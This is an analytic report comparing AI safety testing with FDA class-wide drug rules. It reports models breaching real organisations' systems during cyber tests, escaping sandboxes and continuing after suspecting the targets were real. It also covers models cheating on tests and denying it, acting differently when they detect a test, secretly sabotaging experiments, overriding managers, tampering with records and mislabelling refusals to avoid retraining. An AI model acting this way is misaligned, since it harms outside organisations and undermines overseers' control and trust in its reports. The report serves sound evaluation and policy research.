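
The counts from the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weak evidence that Anthropic's model is more prone to this behaviour than OpenAI's. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, but they weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity. Errors in the instructions also led agents in some runs to treat the task as impossible by the intended route.

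They provide even less evidence about the other five models, which had about nine runs each. A model with a 25% chance of misbehaving in each run would still have about a 7% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

Developers have found similar behaviour in their own models. UK AISI added evidence that models from two companies could behave this way in the same test. That is a reason to check other companies' models, just as the paroxetine data were a reason to check other antidepressants.

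UK AISI seems to have followed up quickly. According to its list of publications, it reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Unlike the FDA in 2003, the institute could run the test itself.

However, the institute had caused the exposure it later reported. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September. The new limits on internet access make the tests safer, but they also mean that later models will be tested under different conditions from earlier ones.

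### Why the scores are hard to compare

The most basic difficulty is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra computing to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around a leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. If testers spend two weeks on one company's model and two days on another's, the difference in scores may reflect the testers' effort. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the full ability of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than four to seven months.

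Treating every model the same doesn't fully solve this. To keep results comparable over time, UK AISI limited each attempt in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). But newer models gain more from higher limits, and UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the ranges. A common limit is like giving patients 20 milligrams of every antidepressant, which could be too little of one drug and plenty of another.

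Institutes therefore have to choose between testing models under identical conditions, which is better for tracking trends, and measuring each model's best performance, which matters more for assessing danger. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's comparison scored less than four points apart on each of those tests, so the choice of prompt could change their order. The order can also depend on the test, as GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5 to 65.6 on one of CAISI's cyber tests and lost by 40.7 to 57.2 on another.

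Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Testers can't easily hide the signs of an evaluation from a model, whereas patients in a placebo trial don't know which treatment they are getting. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noted that they were in a test and acted differently. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent inside one of UK AISI's closed test environments worked out the institute's name. If one developer's models recognise tests more often than another's, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to ability.

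Cheating can also distort scores. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat on cyber tests, for example by using forbidden shortcuts. CyberScoop lists the models as three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked, the models often didn't admit to cheating. UK AISI staff read the records by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the institute's published scores. The institute says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating remains in those scores, though it can't count cheating that its reviewers missed.

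This finding is also useful to every tester. A developer that caught its model cheating might blame its own training methods, but the same behaviour in two companies' models suggests a more general cause.

Even a sound comparison does little good if each developer sees only its own results, because only the institute can then tell whether a weakness is particular to one product or common across the industry. The Trends Report partly fixes this. A developer whose safeguards lasted ten minutes can now read that another developer's lasted seven hours. But customers can't tell which result belongs to which company, whereas an FDA warning appears on the label of the drug it concerns.

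### The American center goes quiet

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has published few of them. Its published evaluations include three of Chinese models: one of DeepSeek's models in 2025, a later one of GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. CAISI can test a model that anyone can download without the developer's cooperation, so it risks less by publishing an unflattering result.

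In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The instruction may have mainly concerned American models, since both of these are Chinese, or it may have taken effect slowly. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped.

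The center kept testing models and working with other agencies. Keeping some results secret may be sensible, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help attackers. But outsiders then can't check the center's methods, and a developer can't learn from problems in a rival's model unless officials share them privately.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. Turnover matters for pooling because much of what testers learn across models never gets into a report, and a new director has to rely on whatever staff remain.

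CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. A House bill would raise it to $20 million, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the center needs more money and said the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn more in industry.

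Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary, CNA reported. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

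It would be most tempting to suppress a finding that all American models share a risk, since the news would be unwelcome to every developer and to an administration that wants them to lead the world.

### Joint tests and shared practice

Institutes can also pool work with each other. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing lets the two teams catch each other's mistakes and gives both experience with more than one developer.

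An international network of institutes has run wider exercises. In one from July 2025, Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and UK AISI led tests on cybersecurity. The Singapore-led part covered only two models. The participants mainly wanted to learn how different teams should test agents, not to rank models or measure the danger. The exercise was closer to the work of CDISC, which standardised drug-trial data, than to a pooled analysis. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on common methods.

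Common methods could make later pooling easier, but they won't help much if institutes can't share their results. A country that tests a model under a confidential agreement may have to keep the most useful findings to itself.

The clearest change in practice after the July incident was at UK AISI itself, which tightened its controls for testing every developer's models after a problem that came mostly from one developer's model. The institute is now trying to spread such lessons to developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of tests to propose practices for the whole industry, which could later become formal technical standards. UK AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements, so each company will decide whether problems in a rival's model are a reason to change its own work.

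## Whether findings about one lab's model apply to another's

A warning about one SSRI is a reason to check the others, because all SSRIs block the same protein, which carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. The FDA's 2004 warning also covered bupropion, which acts mainly on other messengers and had no suicidal events in the only bupropion trial Mosholder counted. The FDA had grouped the drugs by what doctors used them for rather than by their biological target.

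AI models have no single target in common, but they are built in similar ways. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, and developers train them on overlapping collections of public text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks or giving preferred answers. Some developers also hire the same contractors to test their models. Any of these similarities could give rival models the same fault. A fault that comes from public text should appear in almost all models, but one that comes from a firm's own reward scheme may be limited to that firm's models.

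### Do different firms' models make the same mistakes?

One way to measure the similarity of two models is to count how often they pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two models that both miss it by guessing at random will pick the same one a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

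This makes a vote among models much less useful. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. In the Colombian test, a 15-model vote was right on 84.3%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. (Weak models may also have dragged the vote down, so shared errors don't explain the whole shortfall.)

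But the agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option would catch many law students too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this. It takes all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, and counts how often both are wrong with the same answer. It then compares that share with a baseline,

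[pᵢpⱼ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)] × h,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates and h is the chance that two wrong answers match, estimated from other models' answers. If both models are wrong 20% of the time and h is one half, the baseline is about 6%. A much higher figure suggests that the pair has more in common than a weakness for tempting options, though it could also mean that some questions are hard for everyone.

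The evidence on models from rival firms is thinner. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models failed six of the questions, and most of the errors they shared were answers that each model gave consistently when asked again. However, the sample was small, and at least one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

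*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered many more models and found that their known characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often pairs made the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. According to the paper, there was no known public connection between the two. A regulator that could demand training records might find the reason, which outsiders can only guess at.

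The same paper found that more accurate models share more of their errors. If that continues, findings should apply better from one developer's model to another's as the leading developers' models improve. But mistakes in some benchmarks could also explain the pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two excellent models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

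A factual error in one firm's model is a fairly good reason to check other firms' models for the same error. Finding out whether models share harmful behaviour in the same way requires a different kind of test.

### The same misbehaviour test on several firms' models

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated workplaces. Models that normally refused harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it, according to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic called the pattern consistent across the models.

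Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a less even pattern. They ran new simulations on models from six developers, 20 times per model. In one, an AI agent at a fictional AI lab objects to an experiment, but its managers then approve it. The agent can openly override them, secretly sabotage the experiment, refuse or comply. In another, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. The table shows the number of runs out of 20 for some of the models.

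| Developer | Model | Secret sabotage | Open override | Tampering with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |

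Open overriding occurred in all 12 models tested in the first scenario. Almost all the secret sabotage came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't seem to be general to Google's models, since Gemini 3.5 Flash showed none, though a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model's, so its behaviour outside tests is hard to predict.

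Most of the models tampered with records, but the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Rates also varied a lot between models from the same firm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered in 13 of 20 runs, and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. As with the strength of safeguards, a regulator with all these results would still have to test the next model.

In a third experiment, models judged whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused for ethical reasons in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of attempts, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

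The result looks like a trait of one firm's models. But the refusing model was always a Claude model, and the researchers had picked topics that Claude models tend to care about, such as AI welfare and mass surveillance. They had also developed the sabotage scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then did worst in it. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against ranking developers by these results. A search of this kind is better at showing that several firms' models share a problem than that one firm's models are free of it.

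### The breaches of 2026

Simulations do not establish what models would do to real targets. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four companies had such cases in tests run by the same contractor, the Israeli startup Irregular. OpenAI also had at least two others, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

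The table gives the dates that the companies and the press have published. The Hugging Face dates before 21 July come from OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage.

| When it happened | Breach | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (Irregular's tests) | August | 9 September |
| From April | Three other Anthropic models, three organisations (Irregular's tests) | 24 July | Irregular and two of the organisations from 27 July; the public on 30 July |
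| May | Google's Gemini, three companies (Irregular's tests) | Late July, from Irregular | The public on 18 September |
| May | OpenAI agents, the software-sharing service RubyGems | Not public | The public by mid-September |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |
| Not public | OpenAI models, one website (Irregular's tests) | 29 July, from Irregular | The public on 4 August |
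| Not public | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, one outside service (Irregular's tests) | Late July, from Irregular | The public on 5 August |

The discoveries began with one company's disclosure, as they had with GSK's file on paroxetine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It started on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and the next day found three cases among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

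The other firms learned of their cases from Irregular, a contractor. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular also told it about related incidents at other labs. Meta confirmed its case after a press report, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

Google kept quiet for longer. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the company saw no need to disclose the breaches publicly because they had done no harm. Google confirmed them in September after The Wall Street Journal asked. It had notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, but it hasn't said publicly which ones or when.

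### One fault at a contractor, or a fault in the models?

Irregular meant to run its tests without internet access, and the instructions told the models they had none, but a configuration error left the connection open. In one scenario, the made-up target shared its name with a real company, and models from several developers attacked the real company.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the incidents at the four labs were mostly a problem at one supplier, which is less alarming than four labs separately losing control of their models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further. It traces the issue to a single test scenario and finds nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour. But Anthropic says its first three cases came from three different scenarios, so the shared company name can't explain them all. ComplexDiscovery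 also objects to treating the summer's incidents at various labs as the same failure repeated. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke out of an isolated environment to reach Hugging Face, whereas Irregular had left a way out.

The supplier explanation accounts well for how the models could reach real systems, but not for what they did once there was evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that the systems might be real, concluded that they were not, and went on to affect 15 outside systems. An internal Anthropic research model stopped. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, and that the breaches were therefore not misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends).

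In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own cases, but it changed its mind in September after rerunning parts of them with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued attacking in most of the reruns. The same could be true of Gemini, since a model that stops only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of stopping in three cases out of three. Google has published no reruns that would settle the question.

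### What a body with every firm's reports could have known

Suppose that from January 2026 every developer and testing contractor had to report a breach to one agency on the day they discovered it. This is a counterfactual, because no such agency existed.

The agency would still have heard nothing about the cases in Irregular's tests until late July, because neither Irregular nor its customers knew about them. On 24 July it would have learned of three cases at Anthropic, and by the end of the month it would have known that four developers had similar cases with the same contractor. The public could not work this out until 18 September, about seven weeks later.

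Those seven weeks would probably have prevented few breaches in Irregular's tests, because Irregular had already switched off the affected test and warned its customers. They could have helped other testers more. On 25 July, UK AISI began runs in which two firms' models took unsanctioned actions. If Anthropic had told an agency on 24 July, the agency would have had one day to warn UK AISI that a second company's models had attacked real organisations. The warning might have changed nothing, because UK AISI had opened its internet connection on purpose and OpenAI's disclosure was already public.

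The agency could also have asked questions that outsiders couldn't get answered. In early August, The Record asked Irregular whether there were more undisclosed incidents, and the company declined to say. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company's later post gave no total. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so.

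An agency would need the number of test runs as well as the number of breaches. Mosholder could compare drugs because he knew how many patients took each one and for how long. Of the four developers, only Anthropic has published a comparable figure. Its first search found six runs with breaches, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one run with a breach, and four such developers together would have about an 82% chance. This calculation treats runs as independent, which overstates the chances, since four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same organisation.

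To learn of the problem before July, the agency would have needed the test records, which contained evidence of a breach as early as January. With the right search, an agency could in principle have found that evidence and had the connection closed before the breaches of April and May. But Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, an AI model reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious. An agency would have had to search on that scale at several companies, without having been told what to look for.

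### Reasons to expect differences

Even a well-documented finding about one model may be out of date by the time the next one arrives. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. An agency that used the Mythos 5 figure for its successor would have greatly overestimated the rate, though it would still have been right to worry.

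Safeguards also differ between firms, so two models that behave equally recklessly without them could pose very different risks as products. Anthropic's models ran in these tests without the cyber safeguards that it adds before release. By the company's own assessment, the filters on another of its models, Fable 5, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. That assessment is not evidence about Google's or Meta's filters.

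A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the labelling experiment, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 7% when Lynch and colleagues defined the labels more strictly, although it then often gave no valid label. That drop is as large as the gap between Anthropic's models and all the others. Customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools, so a result from one setup may not hold for the same model in another, let alone for a rival's model.

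These arguments are stronger against applying one model's measured rate to another model than against suspecting that the other model has the same problem. Regulators need much less evidence to justify testing a second company's model than to predict its score.

### Which risks look like class effects?

Unauthorised attacks during cyber tests look most like a class effect. They occurred in Irregular's tests, in UK AISI's and in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so one contractor's mistake can't explain them all. But in each case the models had been told to attack something, and testers had often reduced the models' safeguards. The evidence for a shared risk in ordinary use is much weaker.

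Openly overriding a manager on ethical grounds also looks widespread among models, though only simulations support this. Tampering with records is common enough to test for in every model, but the rate seems specific to each one. On current evidence, secret sabotage is mainly a problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The open internet connection was a supplier's fault, and it affected all four developers even though they are rivals with separate products. Several drug companies might similarly buy an ingredient from the same contaminated factory. A testing institute could spot such a pattern if it recorded who built and ran each test, but not from the models' names and scores alone.

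Wrong labeling is the risk most likely to be specific to one firm, since all five Claude models often gave wrong labels and other developers' models rarely did. To check, researchers could repeat the experiment with refusals by GPT or Gemini models, on subjects those models tend to defend. If GPT and Gemini judges then mislabeled as often as the Claude models did, the apparent difference between firms would have come from the choice of transcripts.

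## From a shared warning sign to testing rules for a whole class of products

When a regulator sees signs of a shared risk in some products of a kind, it can impose a class-wide requirement, which is a test, warning or reporting duty that applies to all of them. In American drug regulation this usually takes four steps: someone detects harm in a few drugs, FDA staff judge whether similar drugs are likely to cause it too, a committee of outside experts debates the evidence, and the agency issues a requirement for the whole class. The second step is the hardest because the FDA has to make that judgment before anyone has the data to confirm it.

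The antidepressant warning relied on trials that companies had already run, and it applied one conclusion to every drug. Under a class-wide testing rule, each company must test its own drug for the problem. This costs far more, but it can show which drugs don't have the problem.

### The FDA's powers over drugs already on sale

Before 2007, the FDA could ask the maker of a drug already on the market to run a study or change the label, but its main threat if the company refused was to withdraw the drug's approval. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let it order both.

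The FDA can order a study to assess a known serious risk or a signal of one, or to look for a risk that existing data suggest. It can require a clinical trial only if side-effect reports, health records and simpler studies wouldn't answer the question. The Act allows the FDA to base an order on evidence from chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, so it can order a trial of a drug whose own data show no sign of the risk.

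To change a drug's label, the FDA first notifies the company of new safety information. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label doesn't need to change. If they can't agree after roughly another 30 days, the FDA can order the change. A company that keeps refusing faces fines of up to $10 million. A large trial can cost far more than the maximum fine, but the company could also lose the right to sell the drug.

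### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

Until 2008, the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly because they lowered blood sugar, a surrogate for better health. Companies often left people with heart disease out of their trials, although heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes.

An FDA background document (2018) lists the signals that some diabetes drugs might raise cardiovascular risk. In a 1970 trial, patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone. In 2005, researchers pooled five trials of muraglitazar and counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes in 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug and 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia) and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%.

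Tolbutamide makes the pancreas release more insulin, while the other two drugs make the body respond better to it. The case for a general rule therefore depended less on a shared mechanism than on the fact that no company's usual trials could have detected this kind of harm.

In a draft from early 2008, the FDA warned that making companies prove a heart benefit before approval, when there was no signal of harm, could delay useful drugs, and it suggested long-term heart studies after approval instead. But that July, its advisers voted 14–2 that every new drug that lowers blood sugar should have a long-term safety trial or equivalent evidence, according to *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016).

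The rule followed in December. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its drug's risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. An independent committee that did not know who had taken the drug would classify the heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The FDA could order the later trial under the 2007 Act, but the rest of the rule was formally only a recommendation. In practice, Regier and colleagues found that every new type of diabetes drug went through a dedicated trial.

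The two limits require very different amounts of evidence. If a trial splits patients evenly and the drug truly has no effect, the number of events it needs is roughly

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)²,

where M is the limit and 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of success. Ruling out a ratio of 1.8 takes about 122 events, which was the minimum in semaglutide's pre-approval trial. Ruling out 1.3 takes about 610. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that means following 10,000 people for three years.

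Companies had previously collected far less data. The original application for saxagliptin contained 40 cardiovascular events. Even if those 40 events had split evenly between two equal groups, the data would have been compatible with an 86% higher risk on the drug. Saxagliptin's later trial had 1,222 events.

### What the diabetes trials found

By October 2018, companies had finished eight trials under the rule. None showed an increase in major cardiovascular events, and some showed a decrease. The table combines results from the FDA, Regier and colleagues, and Granger and Sharma's *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (2020).

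| Drug | Type | Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | DPP-4 inhibitor | No increase | 27% higher risk of heart failure |
| Alogliptin | DPP-4 inhibitor | No increase | 19% higher risk of heart failure, not significant |
| Sitagliptin | DPP-4 inhibitor | No increase | No difference in heart failure |
| Lixisenatide | GLP-1 drug | No increase | No increase in pancreatic problems |
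| Liraglutide | GLP-1 drug | 13% lower risk | No increase in pancreatic problems |
| Empagliflozin | SGLT2 inhibitor | 14% lower risk | 38% lower risk of cardiovascular death |
| Canagliflozin | SGLT2 inhibitor | Lower risk | Nearly double the risk of amputation |

Results differed among drugs of the same type, which made it hard to generalise. The FDA added heart failure warnings to the labels of both saxagliptin and alogliptin, although alogliptin's own result could have been due to chance. Pooling the two results, weighted by the inverse of their variances, gives a risk ratio of about 1.25, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.45, so saxagliptin's data lend some support to the warning on alogliptin. Including sitagliptin, which this calculation leaves out, would weaken the case.

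FDA staff couldn't tell whether such differences came from the drugs, from chance or from the trials. For instance, the alogliptin trial was shorter than saxagliptin's and enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency.

The trials were expensive. An industry source told Pink Sheet (2008) that a company might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients, at a time when diabetes trials cost about $30,000 per patient. In the end, the trials typically enrolled 5,000 to 15,000. One with more than 14,000 patients at 660 sites cost nearly $250 million, according to *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure*. *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* puts total enrolment between 2008 and 2017 at more than 160,000. If every patient had cost as much as in that one trial, the trials together would have cost nearly $3 billion.

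The rule also delayed drugs. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA might reject alogliptin for lack of heart data, although Takeda had applied months before the rule existed. The drug did not reach the American market until 2013.

Chawla, Mytelka and colleagues (2014) simulated the rule's effects over 35 years in *Estimating the Incremental Net Health Benefit of Requirements for Cardiovascular Risk Evaluation* and estimated a net loss of 1.8 million years of life. In the simulation, patients gained 20,000 years from avoiding drugs that harm the heart, but lost 180,000 because drugs arrived later and 1.64 million because companies developed fewer of them.

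The largest of these numbers holds only if research budgets stay fixed, so that every dollar spent on a larger trial is taken from developing another drug. Regier and colleagues report that Bristol-Myers Squibb left the diabetes field and that other companies cut investment because of high costs. But according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018), experts writing for the American Diabetes Association that year rejected the claim that the trials were discouraging drug development. If the lost drugs are left out, the simulated loss shrinks to 0.16 million years. The simulation was also published before the empagliflozin and liraglutide results, which showed that the trials could identify drugs that prevent deaths as well as drugs that cause them.

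The rule's designers probably did not foresee those particular benefits, though Nissen says he expected the trials to reveal things nobody was looking for. Robert Eckel, one of the critics Regier and colleagues interviewed, argues that companies could run trials voluntarily if they expected a benefit. A company might plausibly have done so for empagliflozin, but it is much less likely that one would have paid to look for heart failure or amputations.

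The original signal later weakened, and the FDA eventually cleared rosiglitazone. The drug may not have caused the suspected harm, but concern about it helped produce some of the most useful evidence in diabetes care.

### Why the FDA changed the diabetes rule

In October 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10–9 to keep requiring heart-risk evidence for all new diabetes drugs, but the agency withdrew the rule in March 2020. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, notes that none of the trials had found the feared increase in heart risk and that the advisers wanted later trials to depend on signals in each drug's own data.

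Under the draft, the large trials before approval should instead include at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients must have cardiovascular disease, 500 must have moderate or severe kidney disease, and 600 must be over 65. These patient minimums correct the earlier practice of testing drugs on people healthier than those who would take them.

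However, trials of this size could easily miss a harm like saxagliptin's. Detecting a 27% increase in hospitalizations for heart failure with 80% power takes about 550 cases. If 2% of patients were hospitalized for heart failure each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 on placebo would produce only about 160 to 180 cases.

Eight trials without an increase in major events are also weaker evidence about the next drug than they appear. Even if 31% of such drugs raised the risk, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the eight did. The FDA had a good case for ending a very expensive requirement, but it accepted a greater chance of missing moderate harms.

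### The asthma trials

Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) keep the airways open for about 12 hours. They all act on the same receptor, so the argument for treating them as a class was stronger than it was for diabetes drugs.

The first signal came from a British study of more than 25,000 patients, in which asthma deaths were three times as common on salmeterol as on an older drug, though *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists* notes that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The FDA asked for a larger trial, which started in 1996. GSK stopped it early, in 2003, after 13 of about 13,000 patients on salmeterol had died of asthma, compared with three of a similar number on placebo.

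However, the trial found no significant difference among patients already using an inhaled steroid, according to *Prescribing of long-acting beta-2-agonists/inhaled corticosteroids after the SMART trial*. Steroids treat the inflammation behind asthma, while LABAs mostly relieve its symptoms. The danger might therefore come from taking a LABA alone, and inhalers that combined it with a steroid might be safe. But too few patients died to be sure, and the FDA's boxed warning also covered the combinations.

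In February 2010, after three advisory meetings, the FDA told doctors not to prescribe LABAs for asthma without another drug that controls the disease (Koshak, 2010, *New FDA safety warnings for LABAs*). It also advised stopping the LABA, if possible, once a patient's asthma was under control.

The next year, the FDA used powers it gained in 2007 to order trials from AstraZeneca, GSK, Merck and Novartis. Each company had to compare a LABA plus a steroid with the steroid alone. The trials followed similar plans so that an independent committee could pool their results. Four of the five trials finished, and those four included about 41,000 patients, 6,200 of them children.

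The committee's pooled analysis of the four trials in adults and teenagers, including the one that stopped early, covered 36,010 patients. Serious asthma events (hospital admissions, intubations and deaths) occurred in 119 patients on the combination and 108 on the steroid alone, a risk ratio of 1.09 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.43). Over six months, 9.8% of patients on the combination had ordinary asthma attacks, compared with 11.7% on the steroid alone. In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combination inhalers but kept it on LABAs sold alone.

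Only two patients in the pooled trials died of asthma, both while taking the combination, so the results can't rule out a rise in deaths. But they suggest that for every 100 patients who used only a steroid because of the warning, about two more would have had an attack within six months.

A reliable total for what the companies spent is hard to find, but four trials of this size would have cost over $350 million if each patient cost half as much as in the $250 million diabetes trial. The companies spent the money on a narrower question than in diabetes, and the results showed which way of using these drugs was safe and which was dangerous.

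### Epilepsy drugs and heart rhythm

The FDA handled epilepsy drugs much as it had handled antidepressants. In 2005 it asked the makers of 11 drugs for their placebo-controlled trials. Its analysis, announced in January 2008, combined 199 trials with 43,892 patients. Suicidal thinking or behaviour occurred in 0.43% of patients on the drugs and 0.24% on placebo, or about one extra case for every 530 patients treated. Four patients on the drugs died by suicide, and none on placebo.

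The drugs work in several different ways, and only two of the 11 showed a significant increase on their own. Two others had fewer events than placebo. In July 2008 the FDA's advisers agreed there was a link but voted against a boxed warning. That December the agency used its new labelling power to require an ordinary warning on all epilepsy drugs.

This was cheap because the companies didn't have to run new trials, but it barely reduced the uncertainty about each drug. Later trials of five newer epilepsy drugs, with about 6,000 patients, found no increase, although they were too small to rule out a modest one. Those drugs carry the warning too. Patients who stop treatment because of the warning risk seizures, which can be fatal.

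The requirement to test new drugs for effects on heart rhythm has a much firmer scientific basis. In the 1990s and around 2000, companies withdrew the allergy drug terfenadine, the heartburn drug cisapride and several others because they could cause a rare, sometimes fatal heart rhythm disturbance. The drugs treated unrelated conditions, but most blocked the same channel in heart cells. Blocking it lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart takes to contract and recharge, which doctors can measure with electrodes on the skin.

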